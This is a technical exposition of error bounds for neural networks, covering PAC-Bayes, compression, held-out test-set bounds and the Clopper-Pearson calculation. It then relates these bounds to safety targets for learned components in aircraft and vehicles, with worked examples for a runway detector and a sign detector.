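PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") treat networks in the same family differently. Before seeing the data, the developers choose a probability distribution P over networks, called the prior. After training, they choose another distribution Q, called the posterior, usually centred on the trained network. The bound includes a penalty for the difference between the two, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P). This is the average of ln(q/p) over networks drawn from Q, where q and p are the network's probability densities under Q and P. The penalty is zero if Q equals P and large if Q concentrates on networks that P made very unlikely. P must be independent of the data, but it doesn't have to describe anyone's beliefs.

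This extends the union bound for a finite list of models H. If P gives every model the same probability and Q puts all its probability on one, the penalty is ln|H|, as in the union bound. A different prior P lowers the penalty for some models and raises it for others.

In the version that Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, use, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every Q at once:

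kl(R̂(Q), R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1)

Here R̂(Q) and R(Q) are the average measured and true errors of networks drawn from Q. The function kl(a, b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far apart two error rates a and b are. A simpler but looser bound is R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √(c/2), where c is the right-hand side of the bound above.

The proof uses the fact that, for any function f of the network, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under P. It takes f to be n − 1 times the kl distance between a network's measured and true errors. Because P does not depend on the data, each network drawn from it can be treated as fixed in advance, and the average of exp(f) over possible data sets is at most n. By the threshold argument used for Hoeffding's inequality, the average of exp(f) under P then exceeds n/δ with probability at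 most δ, which gives the term ln(n/δ).

For neural networks, P and Q are usually normal distributions over the weights. If a weight has mean w₀ and variance λ under the prior, and mean w and variance s under the posterior, it contributes

½·(s/λ − 1 + (w − w₀)²/λ + ln(λ/s))

to the penalty. Suppose the prior's standard deviation is 0.1 and training moves the weight by 0.1. If the network still works when the weight varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the contribution is 0.5. If it works only when the standard deviation is 0.01, the contribution is 2.3. A weight that can stay at its prior setting contributes nothing. Networks that tolerate imprecise weights, which researchers call flat minima, therefore get lower bounds.

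Dziugaite and Roy applied this to the task of separating the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9. They centred the prior on the random initial weights, since these do not depend on the data. They then trained a network in the ordinary way, placed the posterior around the trained weights, and adjusted the posterior's means and variances to minimise the bound.

For a network with 471,000 parameters trained on 55,000 images, the penalty was 5,144, or about 0.011 per parameter. With δ = 0.025, c is (5,144 + 14.6)/54,999, or about 0.094. Networks drawn from the posterior got 2.8% of the training images wrong, so the simpler formula gives an error bound of 0.028 + √0.047, or about 24%. The original inequality gives a tighter bound of about 16.1%, which is the largest true error within a kl distance of 0.094 from 2.8%. Dziugaite and Roy's calculation includes a small extra term for choosing the prior's variance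 but gives the same figure. The table compares this network with a larger one and one trained on random labels.

| | 471,000 parameters, real labels | 2.4 million parameters, real labels | 472,000 parameters, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error, trained network | 1.8% | 1.5% | 50.8% |
| Test error, randomised network | 3.4% | 3.5% | 50.3% |
| Penalty KL(Q‖P) | 5,144 | 8,558 | 201,131 |
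| Bound on the randomised network | 16.1% | 22.3% | Vacuous |

As far as Dziugaite and Roy knew, these were the first bounds below 100% for networks with more parameters than training examples. They were far looser than the bounds of about 3% obtained from held-out images. They also apply to a network that draws new random weights for every image, which would not be used in an aircraft. The ordinary trained network is near the centre of the posterior and had a lower test error, but the theorem does not bound its error.

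### Compression bounds

A prior can also favour networks that have a short description. Suppose the developers fix a code for describing networks before they see the data, and let the prior probability of a network with an ℓ-bit description be 2^−ℓ. The penalty for choosing that one network is then ℓ·ln 2, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

true error ≤ measured error + √( (ℓ·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

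With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and δ = 0.05, a network with a million 32-bit parameters has a final term of 2.9, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the developers can describe the network in 100,000 bits, the term falls to 0.16. They can shorten the description by deleting weights, rounding the rest to a few permitted values, or letting the weights change only in a small set of directions during training.

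The saving is closely related to flat minima, because weights at a flat minimum need less precision and so take fewer bits to store. In Dziugaite and Roy's first example, the penalty of 5,144 equals about 7,400 bits, while storing all the parameters at 32 bits each would take 15 million bits.

Even so, these bounds are still far from guaranteeing the error rates that matter for safety. Suppose a runway detector makes no mistakes on 55,000 independent training images, about half the size of the LARD collection. With no training errors, the tighter form of the bound is (ℓ·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, where ℓ is the length of the detector's description in bits. For the bound to be at most 1% with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the description would have to fit into 789 bits, or about 99 bytes. The LARD images are also far from independent, so the real limit would be lower still.

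### From digits to language models

Compression made bounds possible for much larger problems. In 2019, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues combined it with PAC-Bayes in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* and obtained an upper bound of 96.5% on the ImageNet error rate of a compressed and slightly randomised image network. Random guessing has an error rate of 99.9%, so the bound shows little more than that the network had learned something.

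Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues obtained far tighter bounds in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2021). For a randomised network classifying all ten MNIST digits, their bound was about 1.5% and the test error around 1%. They trained the prior on part of the training data and computed the bound on the rest, which is valid because the prior is independent of the images used for the bound. But most of the learning happens before those images are used, so they serve largely as a test set. In a 2022 paper on compressed networks, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues lowered their ImageNet bound from 93.5% to 40.9% by training the prior on part of the data instead of fixing it without data.

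In 2024 the same group computed error bounds for language models. These models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and their error is often measured as the number of bits needed to encode the correct token. For a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the bound was 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for uniform guessing. The bound on how often the model's top choice is wrong was 96.4%. Lotfi and colleagues had to constrain the fine-tuning and round the result to make the model compressible enough.

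In a second paper that year, they extended the method to LLaMA2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They counted tokens instead of whole documents as data points, which makes n much larger. Because tokens in a text depend on one another, the proof conditions each token on those before it instead of assuming independence. The resulting bound applies to new continuations of the contexts in the training text and is less informative about entirely new documents.

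Dziugaite and Roy, Zhou and colleagues, and Lotfi and colleagues all bounded the error of altered networks. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that the relation between the original and altered networks is generally uncontrolled, so a tight bound for one may mean little for the other. Nagarajan and Kolter's conjecture suggests that compression and random noise may help by removing the small irregularities that defeat uniform convergence. If so, a developer could deploy the compressed network itself, provided its accuracy is acceptable, and the bound would apply to the network in use.

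### Bounds published in 2025 and 2026

Than and Phan claim to have bounded the error of 30 unmodified ImageNet networks with up to about 645 million parameters. They divide the possible inputs into 200 regions and calculate the bound from the training error and the number of training images in each region. Their best bound is 30.0%, for a network with a test error of 20.3%. If correct, the result would be a large advance.

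The claim has a serious problem. In the basic version of the method, the bound equals the training error plus 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks, because the added term does not depend on the network. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on random ImageNet labels, and it got 4.8% of its training images and 99.9% of the test images wrong. The same calculation would put its true error below about 41.5%. Than and Phan's theorem assumes only independent sampling and a bounded loss, so it ought to cover this network too. Unless the theorem has another condition that excludes this network, the proof must contain a mistake, and the 30.0% is not yet a guarantee.

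A more modest approach keeps a language model's weights fixed and bounds the risk of choosing a prompt, the instruction given to the model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) does this for prompts chosen by their results on a small data set. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10^100 prompts, and with 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the compression formula bounds the gap at 34 points. Most of those prompts are gibberish, so a language model chosen in advance can serve as the prior. If it gives each token of the selected prompt a probability of one in ten, the bound falls to 16 points. This guarantee covers only the choice of prompt for that task, which may be all a developer using someone else's model needs.

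*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, October 2026) combines generalisation theory with formal verification, which proves properties of a program for all permitted inputs. It starts from algorithmic stability, the idea that if replacing one training example hardly changes the model's loss on any input, the model cannot depend much on which examples happened to be in its training sample. Earlier stability bounds relied either on assumptions about the training process that often fail for neural networks or on numerical estimates that may be too low.

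Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker instead compute how much the trained network could change if someone replaced up to k of the training examples with arbitrary others. Their software follows training step by step and keeps a lower and an upper limit for each weight that contain every value it could have taken under such replacements. The software then feeds a separate set of examples through the network, using these ranges instead of single weights, to find how much the loss on each example could vary. A further theorem extends the result from the observed data set to others drawn from the same distribution. With their standard setting and δ = 0.05, this extension multiplies the calculated sensitivity by about 3.9.

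They report bounds orders of magnitude tighter than those from other methods that guarantee valid bounds, but the networks they trained are very small. For the ImageNet and language-model experiments, they trained only a small classifier on features from a large, frozen network, usually with 500 training examples. The limits on the weights widen with every layer and training step, so the bounds become looser for deeper networks.

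The guarantee also differs from the ones above because it limits the expected gap, an average over all the training sets developers might have drawn, rather than the gap of the model they have. A regulator approves a particular model, and its gap could be well above the average. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also derive a bound for the particular model, but call it considerably looser. With 500 examples and δ = 0.05, this bound multiplies the sensitivity by about 56, and that sensitivity has to allow for the replacement of every training example. The paper's main experiments measure cross-entropy, which also depends on how confident the model is, so the results do not translate directly into an error rate.

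### The dispute over explanation

Researchers disagree about whether any of these bounds explain why large networks generalise. Nagarajan and Kolter proposed five conditions for a satisfactory bound. It should be small, apply to the unmodified network, and match the effect of network size seen in experiments. It should also grow when more of the training labels are random, and shrink with more data as fast as the actual gap between training and test error does. When they wrote, no bound met all five conditions. Dziugaite and Roy's bound clearly separates real labels from random ones, but it rises from 16.1% to 22.3% for the larger network, whose test error is slightly lower.

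A bound that is much too high could still help developers choose between networks if it ranked them correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 image networks with different settings and compared over 40 measures of complexity with the actual gaps between training and test error. Several measures based on the size of the weights ranked the networks in the wrong order. Measures of flatness related to PAC-Bayes did best.

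Than and Phan also report a measure that has a correlation of 0.986 with test error across six networks. They calculate it from each network's errors on the ImageNet validation images, region by region, which makes it close to a reweighted test error. The correlation is therefore not evidence that the measure predicts anything.

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues replied to Jiang's study in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proving that for networks with far more parameters than examples, no bound calculated only from the training set and the trained model can be tight for all algorithms and all distributions. Suppose a network fits its training data perfectly. Those data may come from a task on which the network is right everywhere, or from one on which it is right on the training examples and almost nowhere else. The bound is the same number in both cases, so it is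 badly loose in one of them. Even when a bound also uses the training algorithm, it cannot be tight on every task if that algorithm learns some tasks well. As with the no-free-lunch theorem, this does not rule out a bound that is tight on the tasks people actually have.

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of the compression bounds by Lotfi and colleagues, defended the older theory in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). He argues that an extremely flexible model family can still generalise if it has a soft preference for simple solutions, and that PAC-Bayes and compression bounds describe this situation well. On this view, the random-label experiments fit the theory, because networks need a complicated solution to memorise noise, and the bound correctly becomes vacuous for such a solution.

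Dziugaite and Roy's figures support Wilson on this point. Almost identical networks had a penalty of 5,144 on real labels and 201,131 on random ones. The argument in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* against a simple effective class does not refute this, because the prior lets simple and complicated networks belong to the same class. The bound does not explain why training finds the simple solution when one exists, because it only measures the simplicity of a network that training has already produced. Wilson's account therefore seems a good answer to the charge that deep learning contradicts learning theory, but a less complete explanation of why deep learning works.

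The developers of a particular runway detector can bound its error with a test set, without settling this dispute. That bound applies to the detector that will fly, and it is tighter than a PAC-Bayes bound. *Calibrating your confidence* (2026) rates the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data.

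## Error bounds from a held-out test set

Developers compute a test-set bound, which aviation guidance calls an a posteriori bound, from a model's results on examples kept out of training. Because the model is fixed before it is tested, as in the simplest derivation, the bound does not depend on the number of parameters. If a detector makes no errors on 300 independent test images, its true error rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence. The compression bound gives the same guarantee from 55,000 training images only if the detector fits into 99 bytes.

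### The exact calculation

Suppose a runway detector makes 100 errors on 10,000 independent test images, a measured error of 1%. Hoeffding's inequality needs no factor of 2 when only the upper limit matters. With δ = 0.05 it gives

true error ≤ 0.01 + √( ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 10,000) ) ≈ 0.022

This limit of 2.2% is much too cautious because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible true error, including 50%, where the measured error varies most between test sets. On 10,000 images, the standard deviation of the measured error is 0.5 percentage points if the true error is 50%, but only 0.1 points if it is 1%.

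Clopper and Pearson published the exact calculation in 1934. If the true error is p, the probability of k or fewer errors on n independent images is the sum, for j from 0 to k, of

C(n, j)·p^j·(1 − p)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of n. This probability falls as p rises, and the upper limit is the value of p at which it reaches δ. For 100 errors in 10,000, that value is about 1.18%. A detector with this true error would make 118 errors on average, and 100 or fewer in 5% of tests. The limit can be lower than the true error only if the test produced an unusually small number of errors, one so small that the chance of doing that well was below δ. This happens in at most a fraction δ of tests.

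*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) recommends the exact limit over the common normal approximation, which treats the measured error as normally distributed. When Langford applied the approximation to decision trees trained on public data sets, some intervals extended below 0% or above 100%. The approximation is most misleading when a model makes no errors on the test set, because the interval then has zero width. The table compares upper limits at 95% confidence, including one from the kl distance used in the PAC-Bayes bounds.

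| Method | 100 errors in 10,000 | No errors in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 2.22% | 1.22% |
| kl distance | 1.26% | 0.03% |
| Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) | 1.18% | 0.03% |
| Normal approximation | 1.16% | 0% |

The choice of bound matters less for poor models. Langford's example is a weather forecaster who always predicts no rain and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. With δ = 0.1, a Hoeffding-type calculation puts the true error between 26% and 50%, and the exact calculation puts it between 30% and 47%.

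### The rule of three

If a model makes no errors on n examples, only one term of the sum remains, and the upper limit is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = δ. Since (1 − p)^n is at most exp(−pn), solving exp(−pn) = δ gives a slightly higher and therefore safe limit, p = ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

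At 95% confidence and with large n, the upper limit on the error rate rises quickly with the number of test errors, from 4.7/n after one error to 6.3/n after two and 17/n after ten.

To show that its true error is at most 0.1%, a detector has to classify about 3,000 images without a mistake. A detector whose true error is exactly 0.1% would pass this test only 5% of the time, and one with a true error of 0.01% would pass about 74% of the time. To be fairly sure of passing, developers have to build a detector much better than the limit they want to prove, or run a larger test that allows some errors. Life-critical functions have far lower error targets and need correspondingly more trials.

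### Choosing a model on the test set

If developers test many models and keep the one with the fewest errors, the union bound corrects for the selection as long as they fixed all the models before testing any. For k models, they replace δ with δ/k. With 1,000 models, the limit for 100 errors in 10,000 rises from 1.18% to about 1.45%. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) finds little cause for concern here, because test sets in machine learning typically have at least ten thousand examples.

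Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio use the same argument in *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) to explain part of the success of deep learning. Developers usually try many designs and keep one that does well on held-out data. Good results on that data are evidence of a low true error, however large the network is. With 10,000 held-out examples, a billion candidate models and δ = 0.1, their formula puts the true error at most 6.94 percentage points above the measured error in the worst case. Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound gives 3.4 points, because scores of 0 or 1 vary less than that worst case assumes.

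The more favourable example, with an added term of only 0.49 points, is less convincing. It assumes a variance so small that every candidate's true error would have to be below about 0.25% or above 99.75%. For any model better than guessing, this means assuming an error below about 0.25%, which is more than the bound then proves. The count of candidates also has to include every model the search could have reached, even if it visited only a few.

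That count can become enormous when developers look at each result before designing the next model. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that models built with knowledge of earlier test results are no longer independent of the test data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a yes/no label chosen at random. No classifier could do better than 50% on new data. A simulated analyst kept the numbers that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into one classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to that score would have given a lower bound of about 62% on the true accuracy. The analyst tested only one final classifier of this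 size, but had already used the held-out set to check each of the 10,000 numbers.

Dwork and colleagues propose a program called Thresholdout, which the analyst uses to query the held-out set. When the analyst requests a model's accuracy, the program compares the model's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out examples. Otherwise it returns the held-out figure with some random noise added. After a set number of these noisy answers, it stops answering. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the experiment.

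The guarantee behind Thresholdout requires far more data than the experiment used. The published theorem requires about 7 million held-out examples per unit of budget to answer 1,000 questions to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The union bound requires 2,120 examples for the same accuracy and confidence on 1,000 models fixed in advance. Dwork and colleagues say the constants in the proof are not meant for direct application, so the protection in their experiment is an empirical result.

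Another result in the same paper is easier to use. If k bits are enough to describe everything the developers have learned from the test set, they could have built at most 2^k models in response, and the union bound can cover them all. Suppose an outside assessor keeps the test images, requires a perfect score and answers only "pass" or "fail", and the developers have at most ten attempts and stop at the first pass. Before each attempt, they can know only that the earlier ones failed, so δ/10 is enough and the limit after a pass is 5.3/n. If the assessor instead reports the exact number of errors in 10,000 each time, there are about 10^36 possible sequences of results before the tenth attempt, and the limit rises to 86/n.

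### Test reuse in practice

The simulated analyst chose a particularly damaging procedure. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined how much ordinary reuse of a test set matters, using 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate model. Kaggle divides each test set into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public score after every submission, while the private score stays hidden until the end and decides the winner. If competitors overfit to the public part, their public scores should be better than their private ones.

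Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of this. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the overall trend of private scores closely followed that of the public ones. In the other, the organisers confirmed that the two parts were not comparable samples. Differences were somewhat larger among the top 10% of submissions, but usually below one percentage point. In one competition with 24,532 submissions, the best public scores, around 55% accuracy, were about one point too high. A statistical test found more discrepancies than chance would produce, but it treated submissions as independent when many teams probably used the same software.

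*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls these results deeply surprising and emphasises that public scores predicted the private ranking well. A correct ranking is enough to choose a winner, but supporting a safety claim requires the error rate itself. If a detector has a measured error of 0.1%, overfitting of 0.1 percentage points would make its true error twice as high.

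*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches over training settings and found overtuning in about 40% of the runs and none in the rest. Reusing a test set is therefore often harmless, but developers can't tell from the reused set alone whether it was harmless in their case.

### Correlated examples

Langford calls independent sampling the only unverifiable assumption in his tutorial. He accepts it as a reasonable approximation for weather on well-separated days. It is a poor approximation for consecutive video frames, which show nearly the same scene.

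Suppose the 10,000 test images are 100 frames from each of 100 independent approaches, and all 100 errors come from one approach, where the detector never found the runway. The measured error is still 1%, but the evidence is only one failure in 100 independent trials, so the exact upper limit is 4.7% instead of 1.18%. A simple correction is to keep only one randomly chosen frame from each approach, which makes the remaining frames independent if the approaches are.

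A less wasteful correction reduces the sample size according to how correlated the frames are. If the scores of two frames from the same approach have correlation ρ, and each approach has m frames, the variance of the measured error is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent images. With 100 frames per approach and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 50.5, so the 10,000 frames are equivalent to about 198 independent ones. The correction is approximate and requires an estimate of ρ, which a test without errors cannot provide. In that case, the safe choice is to count each approach as a single sample.

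The LARD test set has roughly 130 airports and 55,000 images. A detector that made no errors on it would have an upper limit of about 0.005% on its error rate if every image counted as independent. A claim about new airports requires counting airports instead, which raises the limit to 2.3%.

One outlier among the Kaggle competitions had a similar problem. Its test set had about 4,000 recordings of brain activity, but they came from only seven people. The top submissions' public and private scores differed substantially. Roelofs and colleagues grouped it with a competition whose public test set had 90 examples.

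### Wrong labels

A test measures how often the model disagrees with the labels. When the model agrees with a label, it is wrong only if the label is wrong. The true error rate is therefore at most the test's upper bound on disagreement plus the share of wrong labels.

Developers can estimate that share by having experts check a random sample of the labels. Suppose they check 1,000 and find no mistakes. If they split δ = 0.05 equally between this audit and the test, the upper limit on the share of wrong labels is 0.37%. The test limit for 100 errors in 10,000 is 1.22%, and adding the two limits gives about 1.6%.

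Random labelling mistakes usually make a good detector look worse than it is. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, because a model can learn them from the training labels and then be scored as correct when the test labels contain the same mistakes. In the LARD collection, any mistakes left in the runway coordinates carry over to the boxes, so an auditor has to compare the boxes with the runways visible in the images.

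### Averages that hide a bad subgroup

If a group makes up a share w of the inputs, its error can be as high as the overall true error divided by w. If the overall error is at most 0.03%, the error on a group with a tenth of the inputs is therefore at most 0.3%. An overall limit of 1.18% doesn't limit the error on a group with 1% of the inputs, since the detector could fail on every input in that group and still be within the overall limit.

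To correct for this, developers can list the groups before the test, divide δ by the number of groups, and compute a separate limit for each. With 20 groups of 500 images each and no errors, every group's limit is 1.2%, about 40 times the overall limit of 0.03%. If the test set instead follows natural proportions, a group that makes up 1% of inputs has only about 100 of the 10,000 images, and its limit with no errors is 6%. Developers can collect extra images of rare groups, then weight each group's results by its real share of inputs to calculate the overall error.

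The University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, guidance on assuring autonomous systems, calls for evidence on all defined operating scenarios and for test data that cover them sufficiently. This helps only with scenarios that somebody has thought to define, because a group that nobody lists gets no error bound of its own. A separate bound for each airport would also require independent test images from every airport.

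### Comparison with advance bounds

A test-set bound requires holding out examples that could have improved the model. Langford points out that, for some combinations of task and learning method, adding the test examples to the training data would reduce the true error from 50% to zero. This is an extreme case, but losing training examples does matter when data are scarce. Holding out 3,000 of 110,000 images probably does little harm, while holding out 30 of 100 patient records could noticeably weaken a diagnostic model.

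An advance bound requires no held-out data, so developers can train on all their examples. Langford compared the two kinds of bound on eight small data sets, with 145 to 1,428 examples, using support vector machines, a method that separates classes by a wide margin. The test-set bounds used 30% of the examples and were tighter than PAC-Bayes bounds, even when the PAC-Bayes bounds used all of them. When he compared bounds for decision trees, a bound from the training data was sometimes better on the smaller data sets. Advance bounds can also help developers choose settings during training without using the test data. *Combining Train Set and Test Set Bounds* (Langford, 2002) gives a theorem for combining any bound of one kind with any bound of the other.

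For a large network with enough independent test data, the test-set bound is the better evidence. But it covers only the model that was tested. If developers retrain on all the data after a successful test, the new model may well be better, but the old bound does not apply to it.

After a detector fails its test, engineers naturally look at the runways it missed, add similar images to the training data and train it again. The old test images can then be used only for validation, so the retrained detector needs a new test set. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) advises keeping several test sets.

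Repeated attempts raise the chance that a bad detector passes, even if each attempt uses a fresh test set. If a bad detector has a 5% chance of passing each time, a team that submits 14 of them has a better than even chance that at least one passes. To keep the total risk at 5%, the team can allow a 2.5% risk on the first attempt and 1.25% on the second, halving it each time. To show that its error rate is below 0.1%, a detector must then make no errors on about 3,700 new images on the first attempt, 4,400 on the second or 5,100 on the third.

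## From a safety target to the evidence needed

Safety targets usually limit accidents per hour, per flight or per mile, while a test-set bound limits errors per image or per encounter. To connect the two, engineers work out how often a model error would lead to an accident, and from that how low the error rate has to be. This can replace millions of hours of direct testing with a few hundred trials, but the calculation relies on assumptions that also need evidence.

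### Dividing up the accident rate

Suppose a vehicle may have at most 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, or one in ten million hours. It meets a dangerous obstacle once every 1,000 hours on average, and a learned detector has to notice it. If the detector misses the obstacle, a separate barrier, such as a radar that triggers the brakes, fails to prevent the accident once in 100 times. If the detector and the barrier fail independently,

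accident rate = encounter rate × miss rate × barrier failure rate

With these numbers, 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻³ × miss rate × 10⁻², so the detector can miss at most 1% of obstacles and still meet the target. By the rule of three, about 300 independent encounters without a miss support that limit at 95% confidence. Showing the accident rate directly would take about 30 million accident-free hours, or about 3,400 years of continuous operation for one vehicle.

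In ordinary driving, 300 encounters take about 300,000 hours, a hundredth of the time the direct test needs, because the calculation takes the barrier's contribution as given. Developers who can stage the encounters on a test track also avoid the 1,000 hours of uneventful driving between one encounter and the next.

The miss rate in this formula is a true error as long as the average weights each kind of encounter by how often it really occurs. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) shows that true error defined this way equals the "probability of failure on demand" in IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems. Engineers can therefore use a learned model's error rate in an existing safety calculation without introducing a new concept.

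### What the division assumes

The encounter rate and the barrier's failure rate are also estimated from finite data. Suppose existing vehicles recorded 100 encounters in 100,000 hours. For 95% confidence in the whole calculation, the developers can split δ = 0.05 equally among the three factors. The upper limit on the encounter rate is then about 1.24 per 1,000 hours, which lowers the permitted miss rate to 0.81%. The barrier has to pass about 410 trials without a failure, and the detector about 500 without a miss. Collecting this evidence still takes far less than 30 million hours.

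Independence is much harder to show. Suppose that thick fog makes the detector and the barrier each miss half the obstacles in 1% of encounters, and that each misses about 0.5% in clear air. Each then has an overall failure rate of about 1%, as the calculation requires. But both fail in about 0.25% of encounters, 25 times the 0.01% that independence implies, and the accident rate is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Testing the two parts separately could not reveal how often they fail together.

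Developers can test whether the detector and the barrier fail independently by looking for joint failures. Showing that both fail together in at most 0.01% of encounters takes about 30,000 encounters without a joint failure, which would take 30 million hours of ordinary driving. Testing the barrier only on obstacles that the detector missed does not reduce this number, because collecting 300 misses at a rate of 1% also takes about 30,000 encounters. The hundredfold reduction in testing from the barrier therefore depends entirely on assuming independence. If developers can't justify that assumption from how the two parts work, they have to test for joint failures. Staged encounters still avoid the hours of ordinary driving, provided they are as difficult as real ones.

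### An aircraft example

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this kind of calculation for an aircraft braking system that uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs during taxiing and warns the crew when it finds one. The crew are the main protection, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, which shows how failures of the parts combine into a failure of the whole, leaves 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs. With an average of two signs per flight, this is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

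The detector examines 12 images in the time available, and the system confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six. If the detector misses the sign in each image with probability p, and the images are independent, the system misses the sign with a probability equal to the sum, for j from 7 to 12, of

C(12, j)·p^j·(1 − p)^(12 − j)

This reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai limits the measured miss rate to 0.1, where the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, so on these assumptions a detector that fails on one image in ten misses about one sign in 20,000.

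To calculate how many test samples are needed, Pai sets the permitted error of the estimate to 0.012, half the difference between 0.124 and 0.1, and sets δ to 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality then requires ln(2/0.001)/(2 × 0.012²), or 26,393, independent samples. Pai notes that this number is pessimistic and that a normal approximation could reduce it. If only the upper limit matters, that approximation gives about 6,600.

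Successive frames from one camera are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. At the extreme, a detector either finds a sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. It can then meet the limit of 10% per image and still miss 10% of the signs, 500 times the permitted share. Pai replies that the independence assumption is only for setting the requirements, and that developers must verify the system on realistic, correlated images. But Pai also argues that the requirements satisfy the safety target by construction, and the all-or-nothing detector shows that the per-image limit alone does not guarantee that target.

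The requirement for whole signs therefore matters most in testing. Verifying it at 95% confidence takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign, or about 34,500 with Pai's δ. The limit per image is still useful during training, because developers can check it long before they have that many approaches.

The calculation also leaves out false alarms, and Pai concedes that this makes the requirements too optimistic. An earlier analysis of the same system required only five detections out of 12 and allowed a miss rate of 19% per image. A lower threshold tolerates more misses but also lets through more false detections, which a calculation restricted to misses doesn't count.

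For some models, the size of an error matters more than the number of errors. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) describes a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. Calculating how likely the aircraft is to leave its permitted strip requires the whole distribution of the network's errors.

### Putting error bounds into hazard analysis

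*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) proposes starting from the model instead of the target. Developers would compute an error bound for the trained model, carry it through the hazard analysis, and compare the result with the tolerable hazard rate, the highest acceptable rate of a dangerous condition. If the result is too high, they would add data and train again.

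Kaindl and Kramer call this more ambitious than current practice for ordinary software. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, relies on rigorous development and does not require explicit failure probabilities for software. Pai explains that aviation guidelines also deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and require more rigorous development where a failure would be more severe.

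The main obstacle is the size of the bounds. Kaindl and Kramer mean advance bounds, which they concede still differed from the measured error by orders of magnitude. In the obstacle-detector example, Dziugaite and Roy's bound of 16.1% would give an accident rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, sixteen times the target. A tighter test-set bound can be used in the calculation instead.

Kaindl and Kramer want developers to add difficult cases and near misses during the repeated training, but they also recognise that hand-picked examples change the distribution of the data, and the bound relies on that distribution staying the same. Developers can avoid this problem by adding the difficult cases to the training data but not to the new test set.

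### Targets too low to test

For failures that would destroy an airliner, the usual target is less than 10⁻⁹ per hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defends this target as reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But showing by testing that a system meets the target takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or more than 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying continuously.

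*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails on average once every 10¹⁰ hours, so observing one failure would take more than a million years with one test unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

Fixing faults during the test does not shorten it enough. Butler and Finelli took failure data from six programs and extrapolated how the failure rate falls as programmers remove faults. Finding the last fault that must be removed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining faults cause failures less and less often. In data from some large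 systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

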